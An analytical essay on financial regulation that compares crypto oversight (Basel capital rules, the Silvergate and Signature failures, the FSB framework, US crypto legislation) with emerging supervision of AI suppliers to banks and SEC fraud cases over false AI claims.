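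The Basel Committee's *RCAP on timeliness* (2025), a yearly check on members' progress, listed two new adopters in the year to September 2025. The Committee mentioned none in its update a year later.

Erik Thedéen, the Basel Committee's chair, said in November 2025 that its members had been thinking mainly of bitcoin when they wrote the standard, but that everyone was now talking about stablecoins. That month the Basel Committee (2025) agreed to speed up a review of parts of the standard. In May 2026 it promised an update by the end of the year, but on 3 December it said the review was continuing and moved the update to the first quarter of 2027, without saying which parts it might change (FinWave Japan's *バーゼル銀行監督委員会、銀行の暗号資産エクスポージャー健全性基準のレビュー継続、更新は2027年1〜3月期* (2026)).

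### Silvergate and Signature

The crypto failures of 2022 did little harm to large banks. Banks already held very little crypto, partly because supervisors had discouraged it. The Basel standard does not explain the limited harm, because most of the failures happened before it existed. The Basel Committee's survey for the end of 2021 found only 19 banks with any crypto, worth about €9.4 billion in total. In May 2023, *Prudential treatment of cryptoasset exposures*, a summary from the Bank for International Settlements' Financial Stability Institute, still described banks' exposures as "currently limited".

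Two American banks, Silvergate in California and Signature in New York, owned hardly any crypto-assets but held dollar deposits for exchanges and other crypto companies. Both ran payment networks that let these customers send each other dollars at any hour, which was useful because the crypto market never closes.

At the end of September 2022, Silvergate held about $11.9 billion in deposits from some 1,700 crypto customers, including FTX and Alameda. The average customer had about $7 million there, far above the $250,000 limit on American deposit insurance. After FTX failed, the other customers withdrew so much that only $3.8 billion was left at the end of December, a fall of about two-thirds.

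Silvergate had invested much of the money in bonds, and interest rates had risen sharply. Suppose a bank pays $100 for a ten-year bond with 2 per cent interest, and new bonds later pay 4 per cent. Buyers will then pay only about $84 for the old bond. A bank that can hold the bond for ten years still gets its $100 back, but one whose depositors are withdrawing their money has to sell at the lower price. Silvergate sold $5.2 billion of securities in the last quarter of 2022 and lost more than $700 million. On 8 March 2023 it announced that it would close, and it repaid its depositors in full.

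Two days later Silicon Valley Bank, which served technology start-ups, collapsed in a run. Signature's customers withdrew about $18.6 billion, a fifth of its deposits, the same day. New York's Department of Financial Services closed Signature on 12 March.

| | Silvergate | Signature |
|---|---|---|
| Crypto companies' share of deposits before the run | About 90% | About 20% |
| What started the run | The failure of FTX | The failure of Silicon Valley Bank |
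| Part played by interest rates | Large, because it had to sell bonds at a loss | Smaller |
| Main official explanation | Dependence on crypto deposits, rapid growth, risky funding and weak management | Poor management |
| Cost to the deposit insurance fund | None | About $2.4 billion |

The Federal Reserve's Inspector General reviewed Silvergate's supervision in September 2023 and explained why the bank closed. Crypto was clearly the main cause, since the bank depended on a single industry whose customers all had reason to withdraw their money at once. Higher interest rates made those withdrawals much more expensive for the bank.

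In its April 2023 review, the FDIC named "poor management" as the root cause of Signature's failure. The bank had grown fast on uninsured deposits, which made up about 90 per cent of the total, without a workable plan for losing them. Its managers also failed to see how its crypto customers exposed it to trouble in that industry. Crypto probably made the run worse, because Silvergate's closure had just frightened depositors at banks with similar customers. But Signature might well have failed even without crypto customers. Silicon Valley Bank also failed, as did First Republic that May, and both held a great many uninsured deposits but had little to do with crypto.

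Some people in the crypto industry believe regulators closed Signature to punish it for serving them. Barney Frank, a former congressman on the bank's board, said officials had wanted to send an anti-crypto message. The FDIC's sale of most of Signature's business encouraged this suspicion, because the buyer did not take about $4 billion of crypto companies' deposits. New York's regulator denied this, saying the bank could not provide reliable figures on its finances over the weekend. The regulator's account is more convincing, because a bank that has lost a fifth of its deposits in a day, and cannot say how much more will go, is in serious trouble whoever its customers are.

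Trouble also spread from banks to crypto. Circle, which issues the stablecoin USDC, had $3.3 billion of its reserves at Silicon Valley Bank. USDC fell below 90 cents on 11 March and recovered only after the US government guaranteed all the bank's deposits.

Containment therefore worked for the crypto that banks might have owned, but not for the deposits they accepted from crypto companies. A 1,250 per cent risk weight on bitcoin would not have helped Silvergate, which needed a limit on how much of its funding came from one industry, or enough cash to repay those customers quickly. The agencies' warning about sudden withdrawals by crypto companies came in February 2023, after such companies had withdrawn most of their deposits from Silvergate.

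### AI is already inside the banks

A bank that uses AI to check loan applications usually pays a supplier for the service and owns no AI asset that could fall in value. The danger is that the system makes bad decisions, leaks data or stops working. A supervisor could apply a 1,250 per cent risk weight to the subscription fee, but the fee has little to do with how much damage a failure could cause.

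Basel's capital rules cover losses from failed systems through a requirement for "operational risk", which generally depends on a bank's income and its past operational losses. An AI failure would therefore raise a bank's requirement only after the bank had lost money from it. More capital would help the bank survive the loss, but it would not keep customers' payments going while the system was down.

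Containment suits one part of AI, bank lending to the industry. Under the Basel rules, a bank may not usually lend more than 25 per cent of its core capital to one borrower or connected group, which is $2.5 billion for a bank with $10 billion of core capital. The rule doesn't limit loans to a whole industry. The same bank could lend $1 billion to each of 20 data centre companies, a total of twice its core capital, and stay within every individual limit. Silvergate made a similar mistake, although its depositors, rather than its borrowers, were concentrated in one industry.

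For AI in daily use, the larger problem is that many banks depend on the same few suppliers. Suppose ten banks each lose their AI system on one day in 1,000. If the failures are unrelated, two or more banks will lose their systems on the same day about once every 60 years. If all ten use the same company's model, they will all lose it at once about every three years. Each bank may have good reason to choose that company, since the biggest supplier is often the most reliable, but no bank can tell from its own records how many others have chosen it too.

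Banks' dependence on cloud computing has already caused them mild problems. In October 2025 a fault at Amazon's data centres in Virginia disrupted services for customers of Lloyds, Halifax and Bank of Scotland, and also affected many companies outside finance. Engineers fixed most of it within a day.

A supervisor could in theory limit how many important functions a bank runs on one supplier. But using two suppliers costs more and requires twice the testing, and both may depend on the same third firm. A bank might buy its fraud detection from one company and its customer service chatbot from another without knowing that both rely on the same developer's model.

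### Britain's critical third parties

Supervisors have tried to solve this by overseeing suppliers directly. Under a 2023 law, the British Treasury can designate a company as a critical third party if disruption to its services could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. Usually the Bank of England, the Prudential Regulation Authority or the FCA recommends a supplier after studying how many firms use it and for what. The Treasury hears any objections from the company before deciding.

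The regulators' rules for designated suppliers took effect on 1 January 2025. Within three months of designation, a supplier must send the regulators a first assessment of how well it meets the rules, and another every year after that. Within a year of designation, it must map the people, technology and subcontractors behind its most important services to financial firms. It must also test whether it can keep those services running through a severe disruption, and report serious incidents to the regulators and the affected firms.

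The regulators can demand documents, commission an independent expert's report and order the company to fix a problem. If it refuses, they can criticise it publicly or restrict its business with financial firms, up to a complete ban. A ban is a weak threat against the largest suppliers, because cutting banks off from their main cloud provider would cause the disruption the rules are meant to prevent.

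In January 2026, a year after the rules took effect, the House of Commons Treasury Committee found that the Treasury had not designated any companies. It urged the government to designate the major cloud and AI suppliers by the end of 2026. The delay is hard to defend, because the regime would cover few companies and regulators already knew a lot about banks' use of cloud services.

### The EU's list of 19 suppliers

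The EU moved faster under its Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since 17 January 2025. A supplier comes under EU oversight in four steps:

1. **Registers.** Banks, insurers and other financial firms list all their contracts for technology services and say which ones support critical functions.
2. **Assessment.** The three EU supervisory agencies, for banking, insurance and securities markets, combine the registers. They look at how many important firms rely on each supplier and how hard it would be to replace.
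3. **Objection.** The agencies notify the companies they consider critical, which have six weeks to respond.
4. **Oversight.** The agencies publish the list, and one of them becomes the "lead overseer" of each company on it.

The lead overseer can demand information, inspect the company's premises and recommend changes, for example to its security or its use of subcontractors. A company that withholds information faces a daily fine of up to 1 per cent of its average daily worldwide revenue, for up to six months. For a company with revenue of €36.5 billion a year, the fine could reach €1 million a day. A company that ignores a recommendation is not fined, but it has to explain why. As a last resort, national authorities can make financial firms stop using the service.

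The agencies' first list, published in November 2025, names 19 companies, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, the software company SAP, and Tata Consultancy Services, which is building ASX's replacement for CHESS. OpenAI and Anthropic are not on it. Google is listed as a cloud supplier, although it also develops some of the most capable AI models.

| | United Kingdom | European Union |
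|---|---|---|
| Who designates a supplier | The Treasury | The three EU supervisory agencies |
| What the supplier must do | Follow binding rules on keeping its services running | Cooperate with inspections and answer recommendations |
| Strongest sanction | A ban on supplying financial firms | National authorities make firms stop using the supplier |
| Companies designated | None by January 2026 | 19 in November 2025 |

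The list covers more AI than the names suggest, because many banks use models through a cloud company. Amazon, for example, sells access to Anthropic's models, and Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's. If a European bank uses a model this way, the overseer can examine whether the cloud service is secure and stays available, but it has much less power over how the developer trained the model. If a bank buys directly from the developer, the overseer does not examine the supplier in this way, although DORA still requires the bank to put audit rights and an exit plan in the contract if the service supports a critical function.

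Both regimes were designed mainly for outages and cyberattacks, but AI can fail in a less obvious way. After an update, a model might remain available and secure but start missing a type of fraud it used to catch. Every bank using the model would get the same fault at the same time, and nobody would report an incident because nothing had stopped working. The British rules require suppliers to manage changes to their systems. Regulators could use this requirement to ask a designated AI supplier to warn banks before it changes a model and to keep the old version available for several months, so that banks can compare the two on their own cases.

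Designation does not reduce banks' dependence on a supplier, and could increase it if banks treat it as a mark of quality, much as investors did with admission to the FCA's sandbox. The British regulators anticipated this and forbid designated suppliers from suggesting that they have official approval.

### The American revision

The United States has no equivalent list, but its bank regulators have long had the power to examine companies that perform certain services for banks. In June 2023 they also issued joint guidance on how banks should manage suppliers at each stage of a contract, from planning and background checks to negotiation, monitoring and termination.

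The agencies are now revising that guidance. Bowman wants to simplify it and keep it from discouraging banks from using new technology. She is particularly concerned about small banks. Meanwhile, examiners have been asking banks hard questions about their suppliers. The Daily Record's *Bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* reports that they want to know whether suppliers' subcontractors meet the bank's standards, and whether the bank could leave a supplier after a safety breach.

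Shorter guidance could help small banks if it tells them which checks matter. But even with clear guidance, a community bank has little chance of persuading a large AI developer to change its contract or share its test results. The agencies already share their examination reports on some technology companies with the banks that use them. Doing the same for the main AI suppliers would help more than asking thousands of small banks to investigate the same company separately.

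The Basel Committee approved its final principles for managing supplier risk in November 2025, at the same meeting where it agreed to speed up the crypto review. The principles are for banks, so each bank still deals only with its own suppliers. Only a public authority can combine the banks' information and see that hundreds of them would lose the same AI model on the same day. The EU has built registers for that purpose, but it based its first list on contracts from early 2025, before many banks had begun using AI agents. Because AI is spreading so fast, supervisors need to update the registers more than once a year.

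## Punishing false claims about a technology

Securities supervisors respond to companies' false claims of using a fashionable technology by bringing fraud cases. Limits on banks' exposure do little to protect someone who buys shares because of such a claim. Of the methods securities supervisors used on crypto, bringing fraud cases needed the least change for AI.

### From iced tea to blockchain

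On 21 December 2017, days after bitcoin's peak, the Long Island Iced Tea Corp. announced it was changing its name to Long Blockchain Corp. and shifting its main business from soft drinks to exploring and investing in "opportunities that leverage the benefits of blockchain technology". The shares rose as much as 388 per cent during the day and closed at $6.91, almost three times the previous day's price, according to the SEC's *Complaint* (2021) against three people who had dealings with the company.

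The complaint was about insider trading. It alleged that Eric Watson, the controlling shareholder, told his broker about the plan and that the broker told a friend. The friend bought 35,000 shares the day before the announcement and sold them within two hours of it, for a profit of $162,500. The SEC had already revoked the registration of the company's shares in February 2021, according to Newsday because the company had stopped filing financial reports. Neither action depended on whether the announcement was true. The announcement would have been hard to prove false, because the company had promised little more than to look for opportunities.

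Many other companies began mentioning blockchain at about the same time. For *Riding the Blockchain Mania*, summarised on the CLS Blue Sky Blog (2019), Stephanie Cheng, Gus De Franco and two colleagues searched every Form 8-K filed from January 2009 to June 2018. American companies use this form to report important news to investors. The researchers found 736 filings by 224 companies that mentioned blockchain, bitcoin or cryptocurrency, and had enough data to study 82 of the companies.

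Cheng and her colleagues sorted the companies by reading the first such filing from each. They classed a company as "speculative" if it had no significant commitment to blockchain and no track record in it. These companies tended to mention blockchain vaguely, often as a future plan or when a new director joined the board. "Existing" companies reported something more solid, such as a product or an acquisition. Speculative companies made up 77 per cent of those that filed and drove the surge in filings after January 2017.

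Shares in speculative companies rose in the week around the announcement, especially when bitcoin was also rising, but lost most of the gain within 30 days. Shares in companies with existing projects hardly moved, probably because investors already knew about the projects.

*Blockchain Speculation or Value Creation*, by Autore, Clarke and Jiang, examines the first public news, in any form, of each company's blockchain investment. Share prices rose by about 13 per cent on average, then fell back over the next three months. If the whole gain disappeared, someone who bought just after the announcement lost about 11.5 per cent. But when a project was well advanced, or the company's later accounts confirmed it, the initial rise was larger and little or none of it disappeared. Investors had some reason to value real blockchain projects, but many bought shares in companies whose projects barely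 existed.

### How share prices respond to talk of AI

In *AI Washing*, Li (2025) studied 721 American companies outside the technology sector between 2016 and mid-2024. Li compared how much managers said about their company's own AI work in prepared remarks to investors with the share of employees whose résumés described AI-related jobs. When a company talked more about AI than before, it did not go on to hire more AI staff over the next two years.

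Companies gained little from talking about AI, and the gain was brief. In Li's later summary of the results, a fairly large increase in talk (one standard deviation) raised the share price by 0.2 per cent over three days, but within a year the gain had become a loss of 1.9 per cent. A similar increase in AI staff had no immediate effect, but was associated with a gain of 9.3 per cent over twelve months. The hiring may not have caused that gain, since companies that expect to do well also hire more people.

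The effect is much smaller than in the blockchain studies, partly because Li studied routine calls with investors rather than announcements of a new line of business. It was about seven times stronger when a company was about to sell new shares. Companies also talked more about AI before these sales without hiring more AI staff. This is the most worrying of Li's findings, because people who buy new shares pay the company making the claims directly.

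Written reports may work differently. *Analyzing the market's reaction to AI narratives in corporate filings* (2025) finds that companies with concrete AI disclosures gained, while the market penalised those that were vague or silent.

A few companies have repeated Long Blockchain's trick almost exactly. In April 2026 the struggling shoe company Allbirds announced that it would become an AI computing company. It had no history in that business, yet its shares rose by about 600 per cent that afternoon (Wahba, *From wool sneakers to GPUs*, 2026). Investors had valued the whole company at about $21 million the day before (Quartz, 2026). The shares fell 24.6 per cent the day after the announcement (The Star, *Myseum takes flight after Allbirds in fresh AI rebrand wave*, 2026).

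Jumps like this are unusual. Keenable's *Rename pops of 129–582% in a day, but the gains mostly melt* (2026), which software compiled from press reports and research, cites a count by the asset manager Acadian of 33 AI-themed name changes on major American exchanges between 2023 and April 2026. Most of those Acadian sampled brought no spectacular gain. Fraud law does not forbid such a change if the company honestly intends to carry it out, even if the plan is foolish.

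### What companies claimed and what was true

The SEC's cases concern companies that made false statements about what they already had. Quinn Emanuel's *The First Real Test* (2026), a law firm's review, covers most of the AI cases in the table. Orrick's *SEC settles with fintech and co-founders over allegedly fraudulent blockchain claims* (2026) describes RYVYL, a blockchain case from the same period. Most of the defendants settled without admitting or denying the allegations.

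| Company | What it claimed | What was true, according to the SEC | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphia, an investment adviser (March 2024) | Its AI could "predict which companies and trends are about to make it big" | It did not have the AI it advertised | $225,000 fine |
| Global Predictions, an investment adviser (March 2024) | It was the "first regulated AI financial advisor" | It did not have the AI it advertised | $175,000 fine |
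| Kubient, an advertising company (September 2024) | Its AI prevented about 300 per cent more advertising fraud than rival products | It had analysed no actual data | Former chief executive sentenced to a year and a day in prison |
| Presto Automation, a restaurant supplier (January 2025) | Its AI took drive-through orders without human order-takers | It first used another company's technology; its own later needed human help with most orders | Order to stop the violations, but no fine |
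| Nate, a shopping app (April 2025) | Its AI completed purchases "without human intervention" | Contractors placed the orders by hand | Founder charged; he pleaded not guilty |
| RYVYL, a payment company (April 2026) | Its own blockchain settled all its transactions | It had no blockchain and resold ordinary card processing | Two founders fined and banned from running public companies for five years |
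| GenesisAI, a start-up (August 2026) | It had partnerships with other companies | The other companies had signed only non-binding memoranda | Settled |

Several of these cases have little to do with AI itself. The main misstatements alleged in the SEC's *GenesisAI Corp. and Archil Cheishvili* (2026) were about the company's expected revenue, valuation and customer demand, which a company in any industry could exaggerate. In September 2026 the SEC sued over schemes in which the AI trading itself was fake. Such lies are easy to prove, but finding the investors' money is much harder. Hundreds of small investors lost more than $15 million in cash and crypto, according to Claims Journal's *Fake WhatsApp-Fueled Trades Bilked Investors, SEC Says* (2026).

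### Proving the case against Nate's founder

Albert Saniger founded Nate and raised more than $42 million from investors, according to the SEC's *Alberto Saniger Mantinan, a/k/a Albert Saniger* (2025). The SEC has sued him, and federal prosecutors have charged him with securities and wire fraud. To win, the SEC has to prove that he made a specific false statement that mattered to investors and, for some of the charges, that he meant to deceive them or was reckless.

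A claim such as "we are an AI company" is usually too vague to be fraud. Saniger allegedly made much more specific claims, telling investors that the app bought things "without human intervention" and succeeded 93 to 97 per cent of the time. His lawyers could argue that an order "succeeded" if the customer got the goods, whoever placed it, but that would not explain the claim that no humans were involved.

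The government alleges that the share of orders the software completed by itself was "effectively zero", and that workers in a call centre in the Philippines, and later a second one in Romania, placed them. This should be fairly easy to check against the company's logs and its payments to contractors, because an investigator only has to find out whether the AI or a person placed the order, not how the AI worked.

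A false statement matters legally if a reasonable investor would probably have considered it important. This one clearly met that test, because an investor would pay far more for a company that uses software to place orders than for one that uses people. Software can handle ten times as many orders at little extra cost, whereas a company that relies on people would need roughly ten times as many of them.

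The evidence of intent is that Saniger allegedly hid the truth. He is accused of restricting access to the internal screen that showed the automation rate, which an executive who honestly misunderstood his own product would have had no reason to do. He also allegedly had staff prioritize investors' orders so that the app would seem to work smoothly. After a news article questioned Nate's AI in June 2022, he said that people completed purchases only in certain "edge cases".

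The SEC does not always have to prove intent. In its complaint against RYVYL, it alleges that the founders "knew, or were reckless in not knowing" that their statements were false (SEC (2026)). Against GenesisAI, it used Section 17(a)(2) of the Securities Act, under which it had to allege only negligence, a failure to take reasonable care. The SEC also does not need to show that any investor relied on the statement or lost money, as investors who sue for damages generally must. Prosecutors, by contrast, must prove deliberate fraud beyond reasonable doubt.

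Quinn Emanuel, which defends companies in such cases, points out that Saniger's is the first AI case heading for trial rather than settlement. Until a court rules, nobody knows exactly how much exaggeration the law allows. For example, it is unclear whether a company may call a product "AI-powered" if software does 60 per cent of the work and people do the rest.

### Fines and the money raised

The fines are usually small beside what investors put in. RYVYL's founders each agreed to pay roughly $230,000, according to Bloomberg Government's *Fintech RYVYL, Founders to Settle SEC Blockchain Disclosure Suit* (2026). The same fine for Saniger would be about 0.5 per cent of what Nate raised. Elizabeth Holmes raised more than $700 million for the blood-testing company Theranos and paid the SEC a penalty of $500,000, less than 0.1 per cent of that sum.

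Larger fines on companies would not necessarily be fairer, because shareholders bear the cost, and many of them are the people the company deceived. Nate had collapsed by the time of the charges, so it had little money left to pay a fine.

The threat to individuals is probably a stronger deterrent. The SEC can ask a court to ban an executive from running public companies and to take away the profits of the fraud, and prosecutors can seek prison. Holmes was sentenced to more than eleven years in a separate criminal case. But this threat is also uncertain. Trevor Milton, the founder of the truck maker Nikola, was convicted of misleading its investors but received a presidential pardon in March 2025.

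Most of these cases also came late. RYVYL's false statements appeared in its public filings from October 2020 to May 2025, and almost three years passed between the article about Nate and the charges against Saniger. Private start-ups are especially hard to police, because they publish no regular accounts and have no publicly traded shares that critics can short. Nisli (2026) argues that the AI label raises a start-up's valuation, so founders have a strong reason to exaggerate.

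### Why so little had to change

The SEC could bring the Nate and RYVYL cases without defining AI or waiting for Congress. Shares in both companies were plainly securities, so the cases avoided the dispute over classification that delayed its suits over unregistered tokens. The SEC could identify and reach the people who made the claims, and the evidence was in the companies' own records. Its enforcement staff had also brought many similar cases, including those against Theranos over blood tests and Nikola over trucks, which followed the same steps.

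Crypto and AI enforcement are linked partly through staff. In February 2025 the SEC replaced its Crypto Assets and Cyber Unit with a Cyber and Emerging Technologies Unit (SEC, 2025). The new unit's priorities include fraud that uses AI, and its head, Laura D'Allaird, had been co-chief of the old one, according to DLA Piper's *SEC announces creation of Cyber and Emerging Technologies Unit* (2025). The unit is a documented case of crypto supervision carried over to AI, although the legal method is older than both. It has about 30 staff, compared with about 50 in the old unit, according to *SEC Launches Cyber and Emerging Technologies Unit Aimed at Safeguarding Investors* (Graham, Rubin and colleagues, 2025).

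The SEC's cases over false claims about a technology have survived changes of leadership better than its other work on crypto, as few politicians want to defend lying to investors. Under Gensler, the SEC brought cases against Delphia and Kubient's former chief executive. Under his successors, it sued Saniger, RYVYL and GenesisAI while dropping most of the cases about unregistered tokens. But the SEC is bringing fewer cases of every kind. It brought 348 enforcement actions in the year to September 2026 and obtained about $1.1 billion, continuing a decline, according to WilmerHale's *Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This One* (2026). The SEC's leaders say they do not measure success by such figures.

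### Claims about safety

Fraud law punishes companies for overstating what their technology can do, but it has much less effect on harm from technology that works as advertised. Suppose a lender truthfully tells its shareholders that an AI system makes all its loan decisions. If the system unfairly rejects thousands of applicants, the lender may have broken other laws, but it has not lied to its shareholders about its AI.

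The same law can apply to a developer that lies about safety, because it covers any important false statement made in connection with the sale or trading of securities, whether the company is private or public. Suppose a developer tells investors that it tests every model for its ability to help with cyberattacks before release, but it skipped the tests for two of its last five models. The statement is specific, and test records and release dates would show it was false. Investors would probably care, since a serious incident could bring lawsuits or drive away the developer's largest customers. A vague statement such as "We take safety seriously" would be much harder to challenge, and a promise to run tests in future is fraudulent only if the developer did not mean to keep it.

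In 2022 the SEC brought a similar case outside AI, against the aircraft maker Boeing over its statements about the 737 MAX. Boeing agreed to pay $200 million without admitting or denying the findings. After one of the planes crashed in 2018, Boeing told the public that the model was as safe as any that had ever flown, although an internal review had already found that a flight control system posed a continuing safety problem. A second plane crashed in March 2019, and the two accidents killed 346 people. The case is a good precedent for punishing false statements about safety, but the SEC brought it more than three years after the second crash.

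The SEC has begun to look at what AI companies tell investors about risk. Prentice (2026), in *US SEC's top cop says agency is monitoring AI corporate disclosures*, reports that David Woodcock, the SEC's enforcement director, wants companies to give investors the full picture of potential risks. Investors at the time were worried mainly about a bubble and about AI companies financing each other, so he may have been thinking more about financial risks than dangerous models. EconoTimes' *SEC Enforcement Chief Says AI Disclosures Could Trigger Action* (2026) notes that the report named no companies under examination. It adds that an advisory committee recommended in December 2025 that companies disclose how their boards oversee AI, but the SEC has not made this a rule.

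The law leaves a bigger gap for silence than for false statements. In 2024 the Supreme Court held in a case against the infrastructure company Macquarie that saying nothing about a risk violates Rule 10b-5, the SEC's main anti-fraud rule, only if the omission makes something else the company said misleading. Other rules require public companies to disclose risks, but only those important to investors. A model that helps criminals rob strangers may cost its developer very little, so the developer may not have to disclose that risk. A cautious lawyer might even advise a developer to publish less about its safety tests, because the SEC could later prove any specific claim false. A developer that truthfully says it does no such tests has not defrauded its investors.

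## Keeping rules in force across borders and elections

The SEC kept bringing fraud cases after the 2024 election, but American regulators dropped most of their other crypto policies within months. Those policies were also weaker because customers could avoid them by opening accounts with foreign exchanges. Rules on AI will face both problems, so it helps to know why some crypto rules lasted and others did not.

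### A shared standard, unevenly adopted

The FSB finished its global framework for crypto in July 2023, eight months after FTX failed. The FSB (2023) based it on the principle "same activity, same risk, same regulation". For example, a company that holds and trades customers' tokens should face rules equivalent to those for a broker. The framework has one set of recommendations for crypto companies and markets and another for stablecoins that people might use in many countries. The first recommendation is that authorities should have and use adequate powers and resources (Regulation Tomorrow, *FSB announces finalisation of global regulatory framework for crypto-asset activities*).

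The framework is not binding. In October 2025, the FSB (2025) published a peer review of what its members and some other jurisdictions that volunteered had done to implement it by that August. The EU counts as one jurisdiction in the review.

| Stage reached | Rules for crypto companies and markets | Rules for stablecoins |
|---|---|---|
| Finalised | 11 | 5 |
| Proposed | 4 | 4 |
| Plans under public discussion | 4 | 6 |
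| Partial rules only | 3 | 3 |
| No framework | 6 | 11 |
| Total | 28 | 29 |

Only the EU, Japan, Hong Kong, the Bahamas and Bermuda had finished both. The United States is listed only under stablecoins, as "proposed", probably because its agencies had not yet written the rules under a law Congress had just passed. China and Saudi Arabia count as having no framework, although they prohibit crypto activities.

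Many countries that regulated crypto exchanges did not fully regulate lending, borrowing and trading with borrowed money, which the Financial Stability Board (FSB) considers riskier. Supervision and enforcement lagged behind the rules. Authorities in different countries cooperated on licences and individual cases but rarely on day-to-day supervision, and secrecy and privacy laws could stop them from sharing information.

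The review measured countries' progress in putting rules in place, not whether the rules worked. The Bahamas scores as well as any country in the table, yet it already had a crypto law and a supervisor when FTX collapsed there. A country can finish putting its rules in place while its supervisor still can't see what a company's foreign affiliates are doing.

### Do strict rules drive business abroad?

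Companies often warn that strict rules will send business to other countries. This should happen easily in crypto, because traders can switch to a foreign exchange without moving factories or staff. *The Impact of Cryptocurrency Regulation on Trading Markets* (Feinstein and Werbach, 2020) tested the claim with data on bitcoin and ether from 56 exchanges. The study covered dozens of official actions in six major jurisdictions, including new licensing rules, enforcement cases and court decisions.

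For each action, they compared trading in that country soon afterwards with the amount they would otherwise have expected. Suppose American exchanges normally trade 10,000 bitcoin a day, but trade a total of 45,000 in the five days after a new rule. The expected total was 50,000, so the "abnormal volume" is minus 5,000, or minus 10 per cent. This is evidence of an effect only if trading rarely varies that much by chance.

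*The Dog that Didn't Bark* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2020) reports almost no sign, across hundreds of versions of its model, that crypto traders entered or left a country after regulators acted. It argues that if crypto traders stay put, businesses with buildings and employees are even less likely to leave.

The study is weaker evidence of no effect than this suggests. For some of the American events, the margin of error was so wide that trading could have stopped completely or more than doubled. Feinstein and Werbach also acknowledge in *Does Regulation Chill Cryptocurrency Trading?* (The Regulatory Review, 2020) that outright bans did reduce trading in a few countries and that many token sales moved abroad because of American securities law. A study of sudden changes would also miss business that had settled elsewhere before the rules came, and by 2019 almost all crypto trading took place on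 exchanges without New York's licence.

*Cryptocurrency Market Reactions to Regulatory News*, by Auer and Claessens, found that prices, transaction volumes and user numbers reacted substantially to regulatory news, most negatively to bans and to news that securities law might apply. This conflicts less with Feinstein and Werbach's study than it appears to, because a ban in China could hurt the market by lowering the price worldwide without moving any trading to another country. Feinstein and Werbach also found price falls after some kinds of regulatory action.

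Ordinary rules for exchanges are unlikely to drive most business out of a market quickly. Token issuers are more mobile than exchanges because they can raise money from almost anywhere. A bank's use of AI is less mobile than either, because the bank needs a local licence to serve local customers, wherever its supplier trained the model.

### Three months in 2025

Under President Biden, American crypto policy consisted mostly of letters, staff statements and lawsuits. One of the statements, the SEC's Staff Accounting Bulletin 121, made it expensive for banks to hold customers' crypto. In May 2024 both houses of Congress voted to overturn it, and Biden vetoed the resolution. In January 2025, three days after he left office, the SEC's staff withdrew the bulletin by issuing another one.

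By the end of April, the SEC had dropped its case against Coinbase, and the bank regulators had withdrawn the letters and statements that made banks ask before starting crypto activities. The agencies' new leaders could do all this without a vote in Congress and without showing that the old policy had failed.

Repealing a rule takes longer, often more than a year, because the agency has to publish a proposal, consider public comments and give reasons that will survive a court challenge. The news site Forkast quotes two law firms, Cogent Law and Sidley Austin, on the difference between such "durable, binding rules" and guidance that a later Commission could reverse.

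The SEC's new chairman, Paul Atkins, evidently agrees. In 2025 he called staff guidance temporary and said the agency needed full rules, according to CryptoSlate's *SEC Chair Atkins reiterates need to overhaul crypto rules*. The SEC published an interpretation of how securities law applies to tokens in March 2026, then proposed rules on 18 August, as Katten's *The SEC’s Long-Awaited Crypto Proposal* describes. The proposal, called Regulation Crypto Assets, has three main parts:

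- A start-up could raise up to $5 million over four years under a light set of disclosure duties.
- A larger project could raise up to $75 million a year, with audited accounts above certain amounts.
- A token would stop being part of a securities offering once its issuer certified that it had finished or ended the essential work it had promised buyers, and met some other conditions.

The last part would make someone responsible for announcing that a token had changed status, which Hinman's 2018 speech on bitcoin and ether did not do. But it lets the company with the most to gain make the announcement, so the SEC would need staff to check the certificates.

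SEC Chair Atkins wants legislation as well as a rule. In his statement *SEC Chair Atkins on Regulation Crypto Assets*, he called legislation "indispensable" to stop "a future rogue regulator" from undoing the SEC's work. The law firm Dechert likewise considers the proposed rule useful for small offerings but not a permanent substitute for a statute.

### One law passed, another stalled

Congress had already passed one crypto statute, the GENIUS Act on stablecoins, in July 2025, with votes from eighteen Democratic senators. It requires companies that issue dollar stablecoins to get approval and to back every token with cash or very safe short-term assets. According to the industry newsletter *8 questions I'm watching right now* (crypto research regulation lab, 2026), the OCC finished its rule to carry out the Act on 21 October 2026, and the Act takes effect on 18 January 2027.

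Repealing the Act would normally require a House majority, 60 of the 100 Senate votes and the president's signature. Democrats won both houses in November 2026, but had only 55 Senate seats in the count of 14 November, and President Trump could veto a repeal. His successor could still weaken the Act by appointing regulators who rewrite the OCC's rule or rarely enforce it.

The same 60-vote requirement stopped the industry's larger bill, the Clarity Act. The bill would split supervision of crypto between the SEC and the CFTC, with the larger share going to the CFTC, and would close the gap that left exchanges without a federal market regulator for tokens that are not securities. A version passed the House in 2025. On 15 September 2026 a Senate vote to move the bill forward failed 49 to 50, with all Democrats and four Republicans against, as CBS News' *Senate fails to advance Clarity Act amid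 Democratic concerns about crypto bill* (2026) reports. Even with those four Republicans, the bill would have needed seven Democrats to reach 60 votes.

According to NPR's *A Trump-backed crypto bill just suffered a bruising defeat in the Senate* (2026), opponents thought the bill was too lenient and suspected that the industry preferred the CFTC because it is a much smaller agency. Crypto executives deny this. A vice chair of Coinbase told NPR that tens of millions of Americans hold products without clear oversight, and that even people who hate crypto should want it regulated.

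If Congress doesn't pass the Clarity Act before the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027, the bill expires. Daodu (2026), in *Will the CLARITY Act Pass Before the New Congress Takes Over*, thinks it is unlikely to pass by then and expects Democrats to write their own version. Elizabeth Warren, who will probably chair the Senate Banking Committee, has called it "a bill written by the crypto industry for the crypto industry", though she says she wants a different crypto bill. For now, firms are looking to the SEC and the CFTC for answers (PYMNTS, *Crypto’s DC Blowup Leaves Banks, Issuers and Exchanges Looking to SEC*, 2026), which will again depend on who runs those agencies.

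### Campaign money, from Fairshake to Leading the Future

The crypto industry tried to make its gains last by influencing who sits in Congress. It does this mainly through Fairshake, a super PAC, which is a political committee that may spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates. Fairshake and its affiliates spent about $130 million on the 2024 elections, mostly on advertisements that did not mention crypto. Roughly $40 million of that was spent to defeat Sherrod Brown of Ohio, who then chaired the Senate Banking Committee and had held up crypto bills. He lost, and other politicians could see that they might lose their seats too if they opposed the industry.

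According to crypto research regulation lab, the group spent about $169.5 million in the 2026 cycle, including more than $24 million against Brown. He was running for Ohio's other seat, and this time he won.

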